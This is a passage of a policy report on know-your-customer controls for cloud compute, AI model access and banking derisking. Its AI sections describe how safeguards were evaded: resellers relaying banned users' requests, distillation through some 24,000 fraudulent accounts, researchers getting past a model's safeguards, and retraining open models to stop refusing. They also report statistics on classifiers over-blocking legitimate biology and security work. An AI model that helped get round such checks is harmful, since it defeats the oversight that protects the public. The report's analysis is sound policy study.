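Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC for computing power before the November rule, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), borrowing the term from banking. They argued that a government which controls only chip sales can approve or refuse a sale but do nothing afterward. Control over rented computing is more precise, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access later. They wanted checks only above a threshold that officials would adjust over time, so that the scheme would cover the most advanced AI development and leave ordinary customers alone. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

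Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues took the argument further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), suggesting that providers could secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. They argued that a provider could do much of this with information it already collects, without opening customers' data.

The argument from existing records is strong for capacity and partly answers the objection about cost. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a customer at the limit pays about $13 million a year, and a $50,000 investigation would cost the provider less than half a percent of that. The same investigation would be absurd for a student in Brazil who rents one chip for a weekend. The 2024 proposal would have required some checks on that student too, so a high threshold is better.

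Egan and Heim's argument is weaker on verification. They saw a benefit in warning the government about sudden advances in AI, but to give that warning, a provider has to know which of its large customers are training advanced models. It can ask, and a well-known company will probably tell the truth, but a customer that wants to hide its training, such as Harbour Vision, will say that it analyses camera footage.

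### Objections

A provider could learn much more about Harbour Vision by reading its files, but a rule that rewarded this would also expose the trade secrets and personal data of every honest customer. The November rule avoids this by requiring mainly information about ownership and capacity, which leaves the provider to take the customer's word on recommender systems.

A duty that applied only to US providers, as the 2024 proposal mostly would have, would also send some foreign customers to competitors abroad that asked fewer questions. The November rule avoids much of this because it applies wherever the chips are. A Malaysian or Norwegian provider therefore faces the same limit as Amazon, though the rule does not cover providers that use only Chinese chips.

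It also leaves a gap at home, because a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) points out. Congress could close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, and issue licences and penalties for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it in January 2026, after passing an earlier version in 2024, but it had not become law by early December.

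Splitting orders among providers may be the most serious problem because it requires no false documents. A Chinese laboratory could rent 750 H100s under its own name from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,500, and each provider would see a lawful customer. Launderers split cash deposits in the same way, but FinCEN can compare reports from different banks. Cloud providers don't report customers below the limit to anyone, so no agency can add up a customer's rentals.

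Running a finished model is easy to split across sites, because each user's request can go to a different building. Training a large model is harder to split, because the chips must exchange data constantly and do so badly across distant sites. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary by AIAIAI.FYI, reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training at home and running their models overseas. The limit would do little to stop a patient company from running its models overseas. Reporting customers above, say, a quarter of the limit to BIS would help, though it would also bring in more customers who have done nothing wrong.

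### The first weeks

Businesses reacted before any provider's 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, write that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries that now need licences. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. The licence requirement probably contributed to this as much as the limit on remote access did, but the reports don't separate their effects.

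Some sellers have gone further than the rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips will not supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own earlier condition allowed a neocloud to rent them up to half of its chips. A total ban is easier to check than a limit of 700 chips per customer, which requires the seller to trust the neocloud's count every month. But the ban cuts off a lawful Chinese customer renting 50 chips as well as one renting 5,000.

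Lenders have also become cautious. Four loans totalling $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by late November. Banks are asking for export-control clauses before they lend, which makes them enforcers too, though they are one step further than cloud providers from the person using the chips.

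The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The figure includes both business that may return once licences arrive and business that is permanently lost. It measures sellers' potential losses, not the computing power that Chinese laboratories no longer get. Some of those laboratories had been trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule came out.

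Thousands of Nvidia B300s, a newer chip than the B200, have gone up for sale, but their rental prices have fallen only about 7% in a month, according to Stan. Data centres in Asia are looking for American customers to take the capacity. Malaysia may find it harder to attract them. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the country drew 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of those projects depend on Chinese demand.

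DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a unit of the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, after the US government put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, enough to power well over ten times as many H100s as the limit allows. DayOne can probably survive without Speedmatrix, but it depends far more on its largest customer. That customer brought in 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Reuters believes it is ByteDance, as 황 (2026) reported in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. If Reuters is right, DayOne has a strong reason to help get ByteDance's computing power licensed before February 17.

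## Verifying accounts and watching use: companies that sell access to AI models

A company that sells access to an AI model can see how customers use it, which a cloud provider usually can't, but it often knows less about who they are. A cloud provider about to sign a contract worth millions of dollars has probably met someone who works for the customer, while a company selling model access may have millions of customers it has never met.

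Suppose Ines Moreau, who maintains the appointment software at a small hospital, asks a model to find security flaws in the code, and someone who has stolen a copy of that code makes the same request. OpenAI used nearly the same example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and admitted that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work.

Harmless and dangerous requests are hard to tell apart in biology too. Anthropic explained why with two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

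### Checking the account holder

A seller learns little at first from the payment card on a basic account, but the card can be useful later if the seller notices that dozens of accounts share it.

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that organizations might have to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its future models, and that one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that each person can now verify only one account or organization. A business may have to supply its registration number, official documents and a description of how it intends to use the product. OpenAI may check the documents against public records, but it has no similar record for checking the customer's intentions.

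Anthropic began asking some users for ID in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them. TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data.

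These checks are probably most useful for making it harder for one person to open thousands of accounts. They would do little to distinguish Moreau from the thief, who may have a genuine passport.

### Banned countries and banned owners

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it supports access to its models through its programming interface (API), and warns that it may block accounts used elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. A seller can check a customer's internet address, phone number and card against its list of countries, but a customer can get all three from a supported country.

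In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in unsupported countries to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first such limit by a US AI company. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law can compel a firm to share data or help the intelligence services even when its subsidiary is abroad.

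Anthropic's ban depends on tracing ownership, as does the affiliates rule that BIS issued later that month and then suspended, so both can miss a front company. An exporter caught by the BIS rule can apply to the government for a licence, but a customer refused under Anthropic's ban has no such procedure because the ban is a private company's policy.

Resellers weaken both kinds of ban. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT by forwarding their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. The AI company sees an account in a permitted country sending a great many requests on different subjects, much like the account of a lawful company that has built an app on the model.

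### Watching the requests

Neither company has staff read every request. Small AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers as they pass through and stop those that look dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic afterwards described how it sets its classifiers.

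The company chooses where each classifier draws the line between allowed and blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because honest users vastly outnumber attackers, most of the people a wide margin stops are honest.

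A bank or foundry mostly has to either serve a customer or refuse, but a model seller can also give a worse answer. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model replies instead. Someone flagged by mistake therefore loses much less than a company whose bank closes its account. The seller also loses little, because a subscriber pays the same fee whichever model answers. Hamdani found the same weakness in hosting companies that charge a flat fee. With little revenue at stake, the main pressure against blocking too much comes from annoyed customers.

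That pressure seems to have had some effect. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Researchers objected immediately because the model rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. In August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. For a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions per session by the computer security safeguards in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

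These figures measure improvement rather than how often the classifiers are wrong, and only Anthropic has the data behind them. The security figure also reflects Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. Both Moreau's request and the thief's should now go through more easily.

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so sellers also search past activity for patterns, and staff may review what the software finds. These searches require someone to keep the requests, but many businesses want the seller to keep nothing because the requests may contain trade secrets or medical records. Anthropic addresses this with a system that stores the data on cloud servers the customer controls and by default leaves any human review to the customer. This should work well when the wrongdoer is a rogue employee or an outsider with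 a stolen password, but a customer that is itself the wrongdoer would be reviewing its own conduct.

### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude to train their own models. The technique, distillation, trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. It is legal and common, and Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objected that the three companies had used fraudulent accounts and broken its terms of service and regional ban.

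Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that about 24,000 accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
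| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Most of the requests were probably ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations.

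Anthropic linked the accounts by comparing internet addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. It also found that data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

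The checks on new accounts failed to stop the companies copying the models, and monitoring caught them only after they had collected millions of answers. Blocking their accounts was also slow. The companies bought access through resellers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

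Much of the evidence is in Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion as a competitor and as a supporter of tighter export controls on China. Its account has some corroboration. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms, and OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed published its report.

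The case probably makes sellers look better at policing than they would be with other kinds of misuse. Anthropic was the victim, so it had a strong commercial reason to look for the culprits. It would have much less to gain from catching somebody who used Claude to hack a hospital. The copying also took millions of answers, so it was probably easier to detect than an attack that may need only one.

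Anthropic responded by building better detection software, sharing technical clues with other companies and the authorities, and tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Honest students, researchers and founders now face more checks as well. Fable 5.1 also closed off one known way of extracting Claude's reasoning. Companies can still buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which remains hard to block, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

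### Letting vetted users do more

Sellers have tried to help people like Moreau by checking them once and then allowing them more. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios also reported that it was offering vetted users a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

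Anthropic has two similar programmes, one for security work and one for the life sciences. Vetted users of the life sciences programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research while the model's other safeguards stay on.

Vetting applicants is a better use of identity checks than asking every user for a passport. An employer or a published research record is real evidence about why someone wants to find security flaws, and the seller can carefully review a few thousand applicants. Vetting also gives applicants something to lose. But a vetted researcher may later misuse the model, or an intruder may take over the researcher's account, so the seller still has to monitor what vetted users do. OpenAI's usage policies still apply to them.

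The programmes favour people who belong to institutions. Moreau's hospital could vouch for her, but an amateur who finds flaws in open-source software may have only a passport and some old bug reports to show. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only US organizations could use it, though the company said it was working with the government to include foreign partners. A vaccine researcher in Denmark was therefore excluded regardless of their conduct.

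### Who gets blocked by mistake

Professional biologists have had the most lasting trouble. The August update mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Even when Anthropic expanded its support for scientists, it kept biologists and chemists on weaker models, although these scientists, whose questions look most dangerous, would gain most from the strongest one.

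Other people fail verification because of their documents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts a mobile driver's licence, a scan or a temporary paper ID. OpenAI also requires the ID to come from a country it supports. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that the system had locked the verification after misreading the language of a document. The reply was that OpenAI did not allow retries and that support staff could not reset the check. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, another user reported being rejected with no chance to try again. Forum complaints can't show how common such errors are, since people whose ID worked had little reason to post.

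OpenAI's help page now allows retries or appeals in some cases, but it still says that nobody can manually override a result and that the company won't give details of a particular decision. Rejected customers keep the access they already had, which limits the harm. Anthropic gives users several attempts, then a help form, and banned users can appeal to a team that investigates. Neither company's verification page shows how many people the company rejects, how many appeal or what share of appeals succeed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's more generous procedure corrects more mistakes.

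A student in Shanghai is in a different position, because the seller has correctly established where she is and refuses her for that reason. Better documents or a faster appeal would not help her.

### What the law requires

Most of these controls are voluntary. US sanctions law bars American companies from dealing with certain people and countries, but the sellers chose to check passports, run classifiers, ban Chinese-owned companies and admit vetted researchers.

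One exception came on June 12, 2026, when the US government put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

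Identity checks on every user would not have solved this quickly. Anthropic accepts driver's licences, and most American licences don't show whether the holder is a citizen. Without a credential that directly proved citizenship, Anthropic would have had to ask millions of people for passports, which many Americans don't have.

The order also gave Anthropic a reason to be more cautious, and it responded as the liability model predicts. As part of the settlement, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine programming.

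The state laws passed so far concern the company's own conduct. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks (companies' written plans for managing dangerous capabilities) and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If a company's framework includes identity checks, a regulator might ask whether it carried them out, but that is much narrower than a duty to know every customer.

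Three proposals in Congress take a similar approach:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, originally called for transparency and incident reports from any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest developers would also have needed published safety frameworks and yearly independent audits. Trahan has since revised the bill.
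- The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors had published only an outline by late November.
- Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

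None of the duties in these announcements requires companies to identify their customers. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 were for cloud providers.

The EU's AI Act also mainly regulates the model and its maker. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not prescribe identity checks for users. To comply with the act, Anthropic adds an invisible watermark to text from its newer Claude models. The watermark contains no information about the user.

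A law requiring customer checks would have to cover the cloud platforms that sell AI models as well as the developers. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the check by buying from a platform. Anthropic found fraudulent accounts both on its own platforms and on outside cloud platforms that sell Claude. Lawmakers would do better to start with the most dangerous capabilities than with every account. Checking the passport of someone who wants help with a wedding speech would add cost and collect personal data for almost no benefit.

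### When there is no seller

All of these controls depend on the model staying on the seller's servers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without an account. Companies that publish their weights for anyone to download can't see how people use the model or withdraw it from someone who misuses it. People can also retrain a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests.

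DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published the weights of some of their models. If Anthropic is right about the copying, abilities can pass from a model whose seller watches its use to one that nobody watches. Weaker published models can matter too. Anthropic investigated the Amazon researchers' report and found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic offered this as evidence that Fable 5 had revealed nothing special. It also means that refusing a customer access to Fable 5 would not have stopped a determined attacker from finding those flaws.

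The Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models in July 2026, and Nvidia organized an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026), a critic of the proposed restrictions, argues that the limits Anthropic favours would remove what makes open models good. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs an open model, while Anthropic has never released one and competes with them.

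Congress can put duties on publishers only before they release a model's weights, for example by requiring tests. After that, the only firm still dealing with the user may be the cloud provider that rents out the machine, and that provider usually can't see which model the user is running.

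## Refusing whole categories of customers

A bank can drop a customer it doesn't suspect of anything. Suppose a shop in Minneapolis sends money to Somalia for local taxi drivers and nurses, and its account earns the bank $4,000 a year. The bank's software gives the shop a high risk score from the start, because it handles cash for other people and sends money to a country where an armed group under US sanctions holds territory. Because of that score, the bank does a longer annual review, which takes an analyst 30 hours at $60 an hour, and clears about 60 alerts a year at $50 each. The bank spends $4,800 a year to earn $4,000. In the formula for serving or refusing a customer, c is already larger than m, so the bank loses money on the shop even if every transfer is honest.

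Other shops that send money to Somalia get much the same score, so the bank tends to decide about all of them together. A committee reviewing 40 such accounts sees a loss on most of them and some risk of a penalty on each. A single policy of not serving money-transfer shops is also easier to justify to an examiner than 40 separate judgments.

The shop then gets a letter saying that its account will close in 30 days. US law requires a lender to explain why it refused credit, but banks have no similar general duty when they close a deposit account. The bank also may not reveal whether it filed a SAR. If it gave reasons only to customers it had not reported, the others could guess that they had been reported, so the safest course is to explain nothing to anyone. The owner has no allegation to answer and usually nobody to appeal to, which leaves them worse off than a banned Claude user.

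In 2013, Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms in Britain that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil, a large sender of money to Somalia, won a court order that temporarily kept its account open, but it relied on competition law and could afford the lawyers.

Closing accounts is one form of derisking. *Stemming the Tide of De-Risking through Innovative Technologies and Partnerships* (2016), from the G-24, a group of developing countries, lists others, such as refusing to handle a customer's cash or withdrawing certain products from certain countries. FATF, the international standard-setter, defines derisking as ending or restricting relationships "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". According to World Bank slides published by CEMLA, a research centre for Latin American central banks, a bank may also leave a market for ordinary business reasons, and not all of these withdrawals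 count as derisking.

### Counting the lost accounts

In 2015 the World Bank surveyed two kinds of customer, money-transfer firms and foreign banks. A bank in Belize with no New York branch needs a larger bank, called its correspondent, to make dollar payments for it there. If the correspondent withdraws, the Belizean bank's customers may be unable to pay for imports.

The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) reports on a survey of 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller ones. About half of the authorities, slightly more of the smaller banks and 75% of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent banking relationships. The South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking* gives two-thirds for the large banks, a difference of one or two banks in a sample of 20. Between 2012 and 2015,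 cuts ranged from 5% to half of a bank's relationships.

The other survey asked 82 money-transfer firms, 25 banks and 13 governments in the G20 countries about closed accounts. Among the firms that answered, 28% of the main companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. The response rate was low, and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, pointed out that firms that had lost accounts were more likely to respond. The 45% is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but not a reliable measure of its size. The think tank also complained that banks answered the correspondent survey inconsistently, which made the net effect hard to know even though it was possible to count how many banks had cut relationships.

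Payment records avoid this problem because nobody has to remember or volunteer anything. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), by Rice, von Peter and Boar of the Bank for International Settlements, uses data from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of the payments rose.

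The losses were uneven. In a survey by the IFC (2017), the World Bank's private-sector arm, 27% of banks reported a decline in their correspondent relationships, as did 35% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Rice and colleagues found the steepest falls in countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit finance. This pattern is consistent with banks responding to the risk of laundering, but such countries are often also poor and generate less business, which could explain the falls too.

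### Rules or low profits

The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) called profitability the main factor in banks' decisions. Regulators can cite that finding to argue that banks chose to drop the customers, and banks can cite it to argue that the rules made the customers unprofitable. Both are true in the Minneapolis example, because the account would earn money with an ordinary risk score and the shop would keep its account if it brought in $40,000 a year.

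Some of the decline would have happened without any change in enforcement. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks earned very little interest on the balances that foreign banks kept with them, and new capital rules made some of that business more expensive. Large banks were also shrinking their networks to cut costs. The number of closed relationships doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

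*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) uses confidential information on banks in emerging Europe that lost correspondent banks because of stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules, and matches it to the exports of the companies that used those banks. After a bank lost its correspondent, its corporate customers exported less, and some stopped exporting altogether. They replaced only part of the lost sales at home, so their total revenue and employment fell too. This could happen to companies that were not under suspicion themselves, because the correspondent had judged their bank.

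This is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because it includes a comparison with companies whose banks kept their correspondents. A bank that loses its correspondent may also be badly run, which could itself hurt the bank's customers. But bad management alone is a hard way to explain why sales abroad fell while sales at home rose.

GAO surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018). It estimated that 80% of banks in the region had closed accounts for money-laundering reasons between 2014 and 2016, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Those closures alone would not show derisking, because a bank should close an account it has good reason to distrust. The stronger evidence is that an estimated 80% also limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high risk, because those customers drew more scrutiny from regulators.

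GAO also modelled branch closures nationwide. Counties with more money-laundering risk were more likely to lose branches, but so were urban, younger or richer counties. The border region had been losing branches at about the same time as everywhere else. Some towns there had real losses, but anti-money-laundering rules explain only part of them.

Like the money-transfer shop, charities that work abroad have small accounts and send money to dangerous places. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue, published *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, based on a random sample of 305 American charities working internationally. Two-thirds reported some difficulty with banks, most often slow wire transfers (37%), higher fees (33%) and unusual requests for documents (26%). Only 10% had been unable to open an account, and 6% had lost one.

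Random sampling makes this survey more reliable than the World Bank's survey of money-transfer firms, although the sponsor of this one wanted the problem noticed. It also shows that account closures are less common than delays, which can be just as damaging when the money is for a food shipment. When they had problems with their banks, 42% of the charities sometimes carried cash, by their own account, and cash is harder for the authorities to trace. The World Bank (2015) warned that in money transfers, too, turning customers away could push payments into unregulated channels.

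### The regulators' reply

FATF responded to the complaints in October 2014, saying that its standards call for banks to judge customers case by case and that a bank that drops an entire class without considering each customer's risk is not following them. US regulators took a similar position in a joint statement in July 2022, saying that no type of customer is automatically high risk and that they neither prohibit nor discourage banks from serving any particular type.

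The regulators' reply describes the rules accurately but does not address the cost of following them, and judging each customer is the expensive part. Regulators also did not penalize banks for refusing too many people. Examiners could criticize a bank for monitoring a money-transfer shop poorly, but they rarely asked about shops the bank had turned away. In 2018, GAO recommended that FinCEN and the banking regulators study how their rules influence decisions to derisk, which they had not done in their periodic reviews.

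A regulator could also make it easier for a bank to keep such customers, for example by accepting a shorter review for small transfers or paying part of the cost of checking an account that a poor country depends on. Either would help the shop in Minneapolis more than another statement that nobody told the bank to close the shop's account.

### Employers after 1986

Banks are unusual in having decades of data on their customers. Employers in the United States took on a similar screening duty with almost no preparation. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 required them to check every new hire's documents and made it illegal to knowingly hire someone without permission to work, with fines from $250 to $10,000 for each worker.

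As written, the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 should have caused few wrongful refusals to hire. It prohibited knowingly hiring unauthorized workers, and it protected employers who accepted documents that reasonably appeared genuine. Congress also banned hiring discrimination based on national origin or citizenship status, and it told GAO to report on whether the law led to discrimination anyway.

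GAO's *Immigration Reform* (1990) estimated from a survey that 227,000 employers, or 5% of those covered by the law, had begun refusing applicants whose foreign appearance or accent made them suspect that the person lacked permission to work. It estimated that 346,000 had begun checking the documents only of people who seemed foreign. Including employers that turned away people with temporary work documents or hired only people born in the United States, about 19% had adopted some discriminatory practice because of the law.

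Employers were admitting to illegal conduct, so the true share may be higher. But some may have blamed the law for a prejudice they already had.

GAO also ran 360 tests in which it sent pairs of young men to apply for the same entry-level jobs in Chicago and San Diego. One man in each pair was Hispanic with a foreign accent, and the other was a similarly qualified white man without one. The Hispanic applicants were three times as likely to be treated unfavourably, and the white applicants got 52% more job offers. The tests measured discrimination directly, but GAO had no comparable test from before 1986, so it could not say how much of the discrimination the law had caused.

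To explain this, the liability model must treat the margin m as what the firm loses by refusing a particular person. An employer with five good applicants for a warehouse job loses almost nothing by choosing the second best, so a slight fear of a fine, or confusion about which papers count, is enough to make it reject someone. Small chip designers have the same difficulty with foundries.

Congress had written a procedure for ending the penalties if GAO found widespread discrimination, but it kept them. Later in 1990 it strengthened the ban on discrimination and made it illegal for employers to demand more or different documents than the law required. GAO had suggested a simpler change, a shorter list of documents that are harder to forge, which would have reduced employers' guesswork.

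### Landlords in England

Since February 2016, private landlords across England have had to check that a new tenant has the right to be in the country. The scheme, called Right to Rent, began with a trial in the West Midlands in December 2014. A landlord who checks and copies the correct documents has a defence against the civil penalty, so the scheme too has a safe harbour. Knowingly letting to someone without the right to rent is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

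During the trial, the Home Office, which runs the scheme, had mystery shoppers posing as tenants approach landlords and letting agents 332 times, both inside and outside the trial area. The evaluation, published in October 2015, found no major difference in access to housing between white British and ethnic-minority shoppers, but landlords asked the ethnic-minority shoppers for more information.

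The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, ran a different test for *Passport Please* (2017), varying both the supposed tenant's ethnic background and whether the tenant had a British passport. It found no racial discrimination when both tenants had passports, but when neither did, the British tenant from an ethnic minority did worse than the white one. Landlords ignored or turned down 58% of the minority tenant's enquiries. In a survey for the same report, 51% of landlords said the scheme made them less likely to let to foreign nationals, and 42% said the same about anyone without a British passport.

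The two tests are compatible. A landlord who is shown a passport can check it easily and has no reason to prefer one tenant over another. Without a passport, he has to understand a longer list of documents, and some landlords apparently go by name or skin colour instead. The people affected include many citizens, since about one in six residents of England and Wales had no passport in the 2011 census.

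The Joint Council took the government to court, and in March 2019 the High Court ruled that the scheme breached human rights law because it caused landlords to discriminate when they otherwise would not have. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in April 2020. It accepted that some landlords discriminated because of the scheme, but held that Parliament could justify the scheme as a way of enforcing immigration law. The court reasoned that landlords could follow the scheme without discriminating, and that most did.

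So the courts disagreed less about the facts than about how much harm to lawful tenants is acceptable. In February 2024, after these rulings, the government raised the penalty for a first breach from £1,000 to £10,000 per tenant, and for a repeat breach to £20,000. Landlords can still avoid the penalty by doing the check, but those who find it confusing now have more reason to choose another tenant.

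### Pressure to refuse and orders to serve

US officials have both pressed banks to refuse customers and urged them not to. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, published a list of merchant categories it associated with high risk. The list included firearms, tobacco, pornography and payday loans, all lawful trades. The FDIC withdrew it in 2014. From 2013 to 2017, a Justice Department investigation called Operation Choke Point pursued banks that handled payments for suspected fraudsters. Critics said it also frightened banks away from honest payday lenders.

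On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", which targets "politicized or unlawful debanking". Cooley's *Executive Order Guarantees Efforts Against Debanking Will Continue* (2025) describes this as restricting a customer's services because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disagrees with. The order required regulators to look for past and current policies of this kind and use remedies such as fines and consent decrees, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*.

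The order also told regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the chance that bad publicity about a customer will hurt the bank. Regulators could previously cite it when they disliked a bank's customers, without showing that a customer had broken a law or was likely to default. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC have since written the ban into their rules (OCC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). Since June 9, 2026, neither agency may criticize a bank on this ground or push it to close an account because the customer's business is lawful but unpopular. This seems a clear improvement, because it removes a vague threat that banks could avoid only by refusing customers.

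The banks' own policies are harder to judge. The OCC's preliminary findings (2025) on the nine largest national banks it supervises, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, described restrictions on coal, Arctic oil, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco, adult entertainment, political committees and digital assets. One bank restricted some activities that, "while not illegal, are contrary to" its values. The restriction was often an extra layer of approval, which a customer might get through. Banks restricted most of these categories out of concern about publicity. Digital assets were the main exception, since banks often gave financial crime as their reason, which looks much more like ordinary derisking.

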